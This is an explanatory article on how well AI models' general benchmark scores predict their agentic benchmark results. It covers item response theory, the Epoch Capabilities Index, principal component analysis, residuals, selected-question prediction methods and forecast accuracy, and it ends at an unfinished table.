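# AI models whose performance as agents differs from what their general benchmark scores predict

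## How is a model's agentic performance predicted from its general scores?

Researchers compare large language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of marking. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions. Others test a model as an agent by giving it a job to finish on a computer, which it works through in many steps without a person directing each one. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so results across many benchmarks allow a fairly good forecast of how a model will do as an agent. Some models do clearly better or worse than the forecast.

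*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes two models with similar general scores but different agentic scores. On GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference within the margins of error. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real software unaided, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

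### Exam questions and jobs

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark that tests knowledge and reasoning with 198 separate multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which the model answers without acting in an environment. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that experts with doctorates get 65% right and skilled non-experts get 34%, even with web access. *Superminds Test* (2026) reprints a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a similar collection of expert questions, in which the model must say how many paired tendons a certain small oval bone in a hummingbird supports. The model replies with a number, and examiners grade only that reply, by comparing it with the answer key.

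SWE-bench Verified is an agentic benchmark, a test in which a model uses tools over many steps and is scored on the result. Its 500 tasks were selected and checked by hand from *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark, quotes the title of one task, "Please support header rows in RestructuredText output". The model receives that request and the project's code from before a human programmer dealt with it. It has to find the relevant files, work out what the program currently does and change the code. The examiners then run the project's tests to check that those that failed before the human fix now pass and those that passed before still do.

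The code change needed to solve a SWE-bench Verified task is often tiny. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a five-line fix to the mathematics library sympy, and about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Much of the work is finding the right lines to change, and an early mistake can spoil every later step.

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its context, the text the model can see. *SWE-bench Verified*, a test protocol from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a simple loop in which the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The model can use a command line and file-editing tools. After each turn it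 gets a reminder of how much more text it may read and write, and it must submit whatever it has when that allowance runs out.

An agentic score depends on both the model and the scaffold it runs in. Brand and Denain note that GPT-4o scored 23% on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 33.2% in another. To compare models rather than scaffolds, SWE-bench's maintainers run every model in the same minimal scaffold.

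### How to make a general score

The gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't yet show that either is an unusual agent, because Claude Opus 4.8 might be the stronger model overall and GPQA Diamond too easy to reveal it. The best models now score around 96% on GPQA Diamond, so close to the maximum that the test barely separates them, which researchers call saturation. Checking whether Claude Opus 4.8 is stronger overall requires a general score, a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks.

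A model's general scores can be averaged, but the averages are comparable only between models that took the same tests, and often they did not. Educational testers had the same problem with students who sat different exams, and they addressed it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. A model is rated as capable if it does well on benchmarks where other models do badly, and a benchmark is rated as hard if capable models do badly on it. The fitting procedure adjusts both sets of estimates until they match the observed scores as closely as possible.

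The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's general score, and it rests on one equation from this theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI value), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, α is the benchmark's slope, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. The formula is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks on Epoch AI's list, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13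 on ARC-AGI.

Benchmark scores don't determine the ECI scale's zero point or the size of a point. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Only differences between ECI values are meaningful, not single values or ratios of two values. For comparison, Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, which saw the first reasoning models, models that work through a problem at length before answering.

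Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the scores a complete table would hold. They used whole-benchmark averages instead of the answers to single questions used in standard item response theory, so splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two would roughly double its weight. They also assumed that one number can capture a model's capabilities, though they acknowledged that this is "of course not the case". Any real difference between a model's agentic and general ability appears as error caused by that assumption.

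A general score can also be computed with principal component analysis, using a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible. If models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others, this sum is close to an ordinary average. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. It might, for instance, give coding a positive weight and geography a negative one, and so separate models that the first component scored about the same. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 base models, which are models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions or act as agents. The first component accounted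 for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%.

By construction, the first component is only the direction in which the models differ most, though Ruan and colleagues called it "general capability". Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that in collections of models of many sizes it is largely a stand-in for size. If so, a model that beats a forecast based on this component may be a better agent than models of similar size without being a better agent than equally capable ones.

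### From forecast to residual

A model's agentic score can be predicted from its general score by fitting a line or curve. For example, five hypothetical models might each have a general score, based only on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and a score on one agentic benchmark.

| Model | General score | Agentic score (%) | Predicted (%) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 23 | 30 | −7 |
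| B | 135 | 48 | 40 | +8 |
| C | 140 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| D | 145 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| E | 150 | 66 | 70 | −4 |

The usual method, least squares, finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors. That line always passes through the averages, here a general score of 140 and an agentic score of 50%. Its slope is 500 / 250 = 2. The 500 is the sum, over all models, of each model's difference from the average general score times its difference from the average agentic score. The 250 is the sum of the squared differences from the average general score. The predicted agentic score, in percent, is therefore 50 + 2 × (general score − 140).

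The residual is the actual agentic score minus the predicted one, so a positive residual means that the model did better than predicted. Model E is the best choice of agent among the five, even though its residual is negative. Model B has the largest positive residual but fails more than half the tasks. Residuals from a least-squares line add up to zero, so if some models are above the line, others must be below it. "Worse than predicted" means worse than expected from the other models in the fit, and using a different set of models can change which ones do worse than predicted.

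Ho and colleagues' fit predicted too low a score on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in their own field, so a model built narrowly for agentic work could score far higher on agentic tasks than its ECI predicts.

A straight line works for five models in the middle of the range, but it would predict 110% for a general score of 170. Researchers therefore tend to fit an S-curve, which stays between 0% and 100%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses one to predict SWE-bench Verified scores from a rating based on people's choices between pairs of model answers. The curve was fitted to 17 models, all run in the same simple scaffold. The ECI's equation already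 includes an S-curve.

Because the curve is S-shaped, the same advantage in ability produces a smaller residual near the ceiling. Suppose a model is five ECI points better as an agent than its general score implies, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21. If its predicted score is 50%, it will get about 74%, a residual of 24 points. If its predicted score is 90%, it will get about 96%, a residual of only 6 points. Comparing residuals in percentages can therefore mislead, which is a reason to compare abilities on an index instead.

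### Two ways to get the residual wrong

The five models show the effects of subtracting the general score from the agentic score and of including the agentic benchmark in the general score.

| Model | Correct residual | Agentic score minus general score | Residual from a half-agentic general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | −107 | −2.7 |
| B | +8 | −87 | +4.2 |
| C | +1 | −89 | +0.5 |
| D | +2 | −83 | +0.6 |
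| E | −4 | −84 | −2.6 |

Subtracting the general score from the agentic score puts E second, although E did worse than predicted, and drops B to third. Negative differences don't matter, since only the order does. But in this example, each extra point of general score goes with two extra points of agentic score, and subtraction removes only one of them. The difference therefore still tends to rise with general score, which makes more capable models look like better agents for their level whether they are or not.

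Putting both indices on a common scale removes most of this error. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for software engineering by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on both the general and software indices. On that scale, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models score higher in software than in general. But the two anchor models, one of them a Claude, get a difference of exactly zero whatever their real strengths, and the matching makes software ability appear to grow at the same overall pace as general ability. Subtracting one score from the other is also slightly biased against the highest-scoring models, because the best-fitting line between two indices with the same spread has a slope below one unless they agree perfectly.

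The last column of the table uses a general score that is half the old score and half the agentic result. B's agentic result of 48% is what the line predicts for a general score of 139, so B's new general score is the average of 135 and 139, or 137. Rescoring the other models the same way and fitting a new line cuts B's residual from +8 to +4.2, because the new general score already includes part of B's unusually high agentic result. If the general score consisted only of the agentic benchmark, every residual would be zero and the forecast would look perfect.

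Published indices have this problem to differing degrees. The software benchmarks in Epoch AI's domain index are a subset of those in the general ECI, so the gap between the two indices understates how specialised a model is. Epoch AI notes that the ECI correlates strongly with nearly all benchmarks "as expected", because they are its inputs. At launch, the ECI did not include the long software tasks of METR, another testing organisation, so predicting results on those tasks was a fairer test. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, most of them agentic. By the weights that Raschka, a writer on machine learning, lists for version 5.0, tests of multi-step work with tools make up about 60% of the total.

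The remedy is to leave the benchmark being predicted out of the general score, as Pimpale and colleagues did when they tested principal components as a predictor. If a score includes several agentic benchmarks, removing only the predicted one is not enough, because the others carry much of the same information. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting agent scores from seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and short programming problems, none of them agentic. It is now harder to find seven non-agentic tests that still separate the best models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index because it was saturated, and one of the two tests it added was agentic.

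## How accurate are such predictions?

Researchers usually use a correlation, a number from −1 to 1, to measure how well one benchmark predicts another. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two benchmarks place the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For the five hypothetical models A to E, the rank correlation between general score and agentic score is exactly 1, because each model beats the one before it on both, even though their residuals run from −7 to +8 points. If C and D swapped places on the agentic benchmark, the correlation would fall to 0.9. A high rank correlation therefore means that the general score puts models in nearly the right order, but the residuals can still be large.

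### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for each pair. The median was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 means that two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time, and 0.68 means about 75%. A model's mathematics score is therefore nearly as useful for predicting its rank on a coding benchmark as its score on another coding benchmark. However, the categories are based on subject rather than whether the model has to act, so these figures don't directly show how well exam questions predict agentic scores.

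The correlations between benchmarks are also higher than they would be for models of the same age. Suppose three models from 2025 rank 1st, 2nd and 3rd on one benchmark and 3rd, 1st and 2nd on another. Three models from 2023 rank 4th, 5th and 6th on the first and 6th, 4th and 5th on the second. Within each year the rank correlation is −0.5, so models that rank higher on the first benchmark tend to rank lower on the second. Across all six models the correlation is 0.66, only because every 2025 model beats every 2023 model on both benchmarks.

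Epoch AI gives METR's time horizons as a real case of a wide range of abilities raising correlations. They cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Someone choosing between today's best models, whose abilities are close together, should expect lower correlations.

*AgentVQA* (2026) introduces a test of the visual understanding that agents need and reports how recent models' rankings on it correlate with their rankings on other benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (exam questions that include images) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). Qwen3.8 27B came first on GPQA Diamond and sixth on MMMU-Pro. Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise, because the comparison used only 150 GPQA Diamond questions. A score of 90% on 150 questions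 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, enough for models with similar scores to change places by chance.

### Weak predictions from base models

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) examined up to 12 models before and after post-training. It used each base version's scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and EvalPlus (short programming exercises). It also used the SWE-bench Verified score of each instruct version, which the developer had trained to follow instructions.

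General benchmark scores correlated weakly with agent performance. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while the base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92. But the instruct versions of all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

Qin and colleagues found much the same on Terminal-Bench, where a model works in a command line, and on two customer-service tests. Most of the correlations between general and agentic benchmarks were negative. Chance is a more likely explanation than that base models with better exam scores make worse agents. With 12 models, two unrelated benchmarks will show a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in ten. All the comparisons also used the same few models, so one or two unusual ones could turn many correlations negative.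 The scores came from developers' own reports, so some were missing and some were obtained with different scaffolds.

### Better predictions from 100 selected questions

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, got much better results. They predicted the agentic scores of 14 models, all of them already post-trained, from 100 questions chosen out of 44,238 in 19 non-agentic benchmarks. They did this for four agentic benchmarks:

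- SWE-bench Verified
- SWE-bench Multimodal, where the bug reports include images
- SWT-Bench, where the model writes tests that expose a bug
- GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and other tools

All agentic scores came from the same scaffold, OpenHands.

Song and colleagues first choose questions by calculating how strongly results on each one correlate, by rank, with the models' scores on the agentic benchmark. The correlation is strong if the better agents get the question right and the worse ones get it wrong. The method ignores the sign, so the reverse pattern counts equally. The questions with the strongest correlations go on one list.

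A second list ranks the questions by the strength of each correlation multiplied by the question's leverage, which measures how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of models and questions. These patterns come from singular value decomposition, the calculation behind principal component analysis. A question that correlates with the agentic scores but has little to do with the broad differences between models ranks lower on this list.

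For each list, they then reduce the models' results to a few summary numbers and use least squares to find the weights that best convert those numbers into agentic scores. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two resulting predictions.

Agentic benchmarks contain only a few hundred tasks, so a model's score depends partly on which tasks are included. Song and colleagues address this by bootstrapping, which means they draw many random samples of the tasks, allowing repeats, and fit the weights to the scores from all the samples together. Without this step, the average rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

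The researchers tested the method with leave-one-out cross-validation. They set aside one of the 14 models, used the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the weights, and then predicted the agentic score of the model they had set aside. They repeated this for each model. In a separate test with the same questions, they predicted which of two models would do better.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
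|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The headline results, an error below 4 points and a rank correlation above 0.80, are averages over the four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error, 2.1 points, but also the lowest rank correlation, which is possible because the models' scores on it are so close together. Song and colleagues also tried the lasso, a form of regression that gives most questions a weight of zero. On SWE-bench Verified its average error was only 2.8 points, even though its rank correlation of 0.15 means it ranked the models little better than chance. The 2.1-point error is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

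The chosen questions differ between the four benchmarks. For GAIA, 37 of the 100 came from PlanBench, a planning test, and 26 from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Both make sense for research tasks with many steps and strict answer formats. For SWT-Bench, 56 came from PlanBench. Every question requires reasoning and instruction-following. Beyond those, the most common skill for SWE-bench Multimodal was combining information from long texts, which 38 questions required.

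For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 chosen questions came from VisualWebBench, which uses screenshots of web pages, and VisualPuzzles, which uses picture puzzles, even though SWE-bench Verified's own tasks contain only text. Only 7 questions tested writing code. Song and colleagues argue that nearly all 14 models can already write short programs, so programming questions don't separate them the way visual questions do. If so, the chosen questions are a poor guide to the skills an agent uses. Visual questions might predict software repair only because the developers who put the most work into agents also put the most into image understanding.

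### Why both results can be true

Qin and colleagues made a harder prediction than Song and colleagues, because they used general scores from before post-training to predict agentic scores from after it, and developers post-train their models differently. Song and colleagues took both scores from the same post-trained model, so post-training could affect both.

Post-training can't be the whole explanation for poor predictions, because some tests of base models do predict agentic scores. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compared the benchmark scores of ten base models with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions. The rank correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval and 0.09 for MBPP, both sets of short programming exercises, but 0.83 for a version of RepoBench, where the model completes code that depends on other files in the same project. With only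 ten models these figures are rough, and 0.83 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.96. Still, the differences between benchmarks are large, even though every comparison was between a base model and its post-trained version.

Yu and colleagues made still more accurate predictions using records of agents' work. Most base models can't operate the tools well enough to finish a task, so the researchers took successful runs by leading post-trained models. They reran the project's tests after every change to the code to find the decisive step, the first one after which the tests passed. They then showed each base model everything before that step and measured how much probability it gave to the successful agent's next action. With runs from a separate benchmark, DeepSWE, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the base models' post-trained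 versions. So base models already differ in ways that predict how good they will be as agents, and the usual exam benchmarks miss much of this difference.

They also gave three of the base models identical further training. The three ranked in the same order on SWE-bench Verified as the developers' own versions, which would happen by chance one time in six.

Saturation helps explain why the usual benchmarks don't reveal differences in agent performance. Six models within two points of each other on MMLU are practically tied. Song and colleagues' question pool included MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP, but their method could keep the few questions that separated the models and drop the rest.

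Qin and colleagues turned steps from successful agent runs and other real tasks into multiple-choice and completion questions. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their instruct versions. Yu and colleagues later audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice questions and judged 43% invalid, because the marked answer was wrong or was not the only right one. Scores on the test may still predict agentic scores, but it is hard to know what the test measures.

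When there are thousands of questions to choose from and only a few models, some questions can match the agentic ranking by chance. In each round of the leave-one-out test, Song and colleagues chose from 44,238 questions using 13 models. Suppose the models answered every question by tossing a coin. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 different patterns of right and wrong answers, so each pattern would come up about five times. In 24 of those patterns, every model above some point in the agentic ranking is right and every model below it is wrong, or the reverse. About 130 questions, more than the 100 needed, would therefore look like ideal predictors even though they contained no information.

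When Song and colleagues fitted the lasso to all 14 models, it reproduced the models' SWE-bench Verified scores with no error and a rank correlation of 1.00. On models left out of the fit, the rank correlation was 0.15. The rank correlation for their own method fell less, from 0.94 to 0.67.

Leaving one model out guards against this kind of luck, because luck in choosing questions that fit the other models doesn't carry over to the model left out. The test is still fairly easy, because the method seldom had to predict the performance of a model unlike all the others. Eleven of the 14 models have a relative from the same developer in the set, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models with a new architecture or a new kind of training. They also warn that a developer who knew the 100 questions could train on them.

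The method's errors are likely to be smaller than the residuals from a general score, so even if it works as well as reported, a general score could still leave large residuals. A general score is the same number whatever it is used to predict, while Song and colleagues choose new questions and fit new weights for each agentic benchmark. If some models are unusually good agents, the method will favour questions on which those models do well, and its predictions will already include part of their advantage.

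### Forecasts of stronger and later models

A more demanding test is to predict the scores of models stronger than any used to make the prediction. Ruan and colleagues did this in 2024 with AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agentic tasks. They set aside the top 10% of models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' scores, using the first three principal components of seven non-agentic benchmarks. The curve accurately predicted the stronger models' scores, which were more than 10 points above the weaker models' scores, but this amounts to only three predictions about two models.

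HumanEval had a large weight for both collections in Ruan and colleagues' fit, but it correlated negatively with agentic scores in Yu and colleagues' comparison two years later. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Ruan and colleagues used instruction-tuned models for this test and Yu and colleagues tested base models. Still, the difference suggests that a benchmark can stop being a good predictor within a couple of years, once most models do well on it.

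Before making forecasts in February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues tested several possible predictors on 38 models and six non-agentic benchmarks. They fitted curves to older models and tested them on newer ones. The typical error was about 7 percentage points with the first principal component, 8 with Elo (a rating based on people's choices between model answers), 10 with the amount of computation used in training, and 15 with the release date alone.

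For agentic benchmarks they forecast in two steps, because nobody yet knew the ratings of future models. They used a straight line to predict the best model's rating at a given date, then used their S-curve to convert that rating into an agentic score. They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best available scaffolds. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

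Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best results by the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. Besides SWE-bench Verified, the table includes Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffolds | Median survey forecast | Best result by end of 2025 |
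|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best scaffolds was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On both benchmarks it was within 4 points of the survey's forecast, so the statistical method had no clear advantage over people's judgement. On RE-Bench the survey was much closer to the actual result, but that result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, so the comparison isn't exact.

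Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low. In February 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers published new results from their minimal scaffold. The best score was 76.8%, by Claude Opus 4.5, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). That was about 23 points above the forecast for January. Pimpale and colleagues expected simple scaffolds to reach 90% in January 2028, but by September 2026 Vals AI, another testing company, had reported 97% for Claude Opus 5 in such a scaffold. Their forecast for the best scaffolds was far more accurate. They expected 90% around March 2026, and Insidejob, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April.

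Pimpale and colleagues expected the best scaffolds to add 33 points on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. The actual gap between the best result overall and the best result in a simple scaffold was about 4 points. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the forecasts were based almost entirely on models from before reasoning models became common. A model that reasons at length can probably do some of the planning and checking that elaborate scaffolds used to provide.

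The forecasts extend ratings along a straight line and then convert them to agentic scores with an S-curve, and either step can be wrong. If ratings rose faster than the line, the S-curve could still be right, and the new models would have no unusual residuals. But if the new models did better as agents than older models with the same ratings would have, nearly all of them would have positive residuals on the old curve. The forecasts were for the best model at a given date, so their errors don't show which of these happened. Checking would require putting the new models' actual ratings into the old curve.

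## What remains in benchmark scores once general capability is taken out?

A model may score higher on one benchmark than its general capability predicts because of luck or a quirk of that test. Luck is less likely if the same models score higher than predicted on several agentic benchmarks. Principal component analysis can be used to find such shared patterns in a whole table of scores. The first component represents general capability, and the later ones show which benchmarks still rise and fall together once it is removed.

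Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Greg Burnham, applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Burnham found one large general component and a much smaller one that gives more weight to agentic benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on the smaller component.

### The "Claudiness" component

Burnham kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had scores at several reasoning settings, Burnham used the best one. Burnham converted the scores to the logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, going from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large a change as going from 50% to 55%. Principal component analysis requires a complete table, so Burnham then filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five models with the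 most similar results, giving the closest models the most weight.

The general component captures about half the variation in scores between models. Its weights are all positive and mostly similar. They include 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

The next component has these as its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
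|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Jobs on a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Jobs on a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

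Burnham's first description of it was "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague who saw the weights answered that it was Claude, and the models at the two ends bear this out:

| Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPT-5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-4o mini |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o (November 2024) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
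| Claude Opus 4 | o4-mini |

The five models that score lowest on this component are all from OpenAI. They include GPT-5, one of the strongest models of its time, and GPT-4o mini, a small and much weaker one, so the component doesn't simply rank models by general capability.

The squares of a component's weights add up to one, so each square is that benchmark's share of the component. The four agentic benchmarks in the table contribute 54%, the three with negative weights 27%, and all the others together 19%. SWE-bench Verified is among those others, so its weight can't be larger than 0.26 in either direction. The component therefore has more to do with operating a computer, office work and a game than with repairing software.

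### Skill, chance or one developer's priorities?

The negative weights are partly a product of the method. Principal components have to be orthogonal, so multiplying each benchmark's weight in one component by its weight in another and adding up the products must give zero. Since the general component has only positive weights, every other component must have some negative ones. Whatever remains after removing general capability will therefore look like a trade-off. The weight of −0.26 on FrontierMath Tier 4 means only that Claude models did worse at mathematics than their general level would suggest, not that they were bad at it.

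The same effect appears in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which removed the general component from the scores of 19 models on five non-agentic benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer took this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but removing the general component from five benchmarks with nearly equal weights, as these had, pushes the average correlation to about −0.25 whether or not the models are specialised. The correlations that stayed clearly positive, such as 0.59 between competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, are better evidence of specialised abilities.

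A high score on Burnham's component is thus not enough to show that a model is an unusually good agent. A model's score on the component rises by 0.35 for each point it gains on OSWorld or loses on VideoMME. A model with ordinary agentic results could rank high because it was poor at video, picture puzzles and mathematics.

The component could also be noise. Burnham checked this with parallel analysis, which compares the components of the real data with those of randomly generated data of the same shape. Random data also has a largest and a second-largest component, so a component of the real data is convincing only if it is bigger than the random component of the same rank. The general component was far bigger, but Burnham calls the Claudiness component "borderline significant", and the rest were small enough to be noise.

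Filled-in scores make even the borderline result less certain. Between them, the two components have their largest weights on 18 benchmarks, so a model with the minimum of eight real scores had at least ten filled in. Suppose nobody had tested GPT-4o mini on OSUniverse. Its filled-in score would be an average from models that did about as well on other tests, and would add no information about how well GPT-4o mini can use a computer. The other versions of GPT-4o would probably get almost the same score, averaged from the same models. A handful of real results could then look like a pattern across many models.

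Filling in missing scores from similar models can create correlations even in random data. Parallel analysis is therefore a fair test only if the random table has the same gaps as the real one, filled in the same way. Burnham says only that the random table had the same shape, so the test may have been too lenient.

The five Claude models at the top are harder to explain by chance. If a quarter of the models in the analysis were Claudes, five models picked at random would all be Claudes about one time in a thousand. But the five are closely related. Two are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart, and Anthropic presumably used similar data and methods for all of them. Whatever sets one apart, whether a real skill or a habit that happens to suit these benchmarks, probably sets the others apart too, so the list is closer to one observation about a developer than to five observations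 about models.

Burnham thinks the component reflects Anthropic's priorities and is a little evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately. Epoch AI later found that Claude models do better at software and worse at mathematics than they do overall, which is consistent with this interpretation.

Kearns notes that principal component analysis has another weakness, because it treats all variation in the scores as shared between benchmarks. If certain models lose points because one test has an odd answer format, those losses can affect the components. Factor analysis, a related method from psychology, also explains many scores by a few underlying abilities, but it gives each test its own error term to account for such quirks. It would not remove an error common to all the agentic benchmarks, such as the advantage one developer's models get from a style of scaffold that suits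 them.

Models from the same developer tend to work in similar ways. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies factor analysis to agents' behavior instead of their scores. One of its factors is how "planful" a model is. Models low on this factor act without stating a plan, or plan once at the start and then run long batches of commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, while GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini scored lowest. Almost every OpenAI model scored below zero. This resembles the split between Claude and OpenAI models in Burnham's component, although Kimi K3 comes from a different developer, Moonshot AI. The factor depends on stated plans, so a model that planned without writing the plan down would also score low.

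Repeating Burnham's analysis without the Claude models would help show whether the component reflects a skill or one developer's profile. If The Agent Company, OSWorld and OSUniverse still had large weights with the same sign, other developers' models must also differ in something these benchmarks share. If the component disappeared, it mainly described Claude.

### A model with four abilities

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, extended the ECI from one ability to four. It used multidimensional item response theory, in which every test-taker has several abilities and every benchmark has a loading for each ability, a number that determines how much that ability counts. A standard way to write such a model is:

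expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, the four a's are the benchmark's loadings, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. With a single ability and no guessing, the equation is the same as the ECI's in different notation.

The equation lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Take a benchmark with a loading of 1 on agentic ability, 0.5 on science and 0 on the other two, a difficulty of 2 and no guessing. A model with an agentic ability of 2 and a science ability of 1 has a weighted sum of 2.5 and an expected score of 62%, and so does a model with an agentic ability of 1 and a science ability of 3. Such compensation may be unrealistic for agentic tasks, since knowing more chemistry won't help an agent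 that loses track of its work. The lab also tried an equation in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't converge.

The lab included groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. People with no special training solve nearly all of VPCT's picture puzzles but do poorly on GPQA Diamond, while many models do the opposite. A single general ability can't explain both patterns, because it would require the two benchmarks to have the same order of difficulty for everyone.

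The four abilities, or axes, come out of the fit without names. The lab named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it and on little else:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
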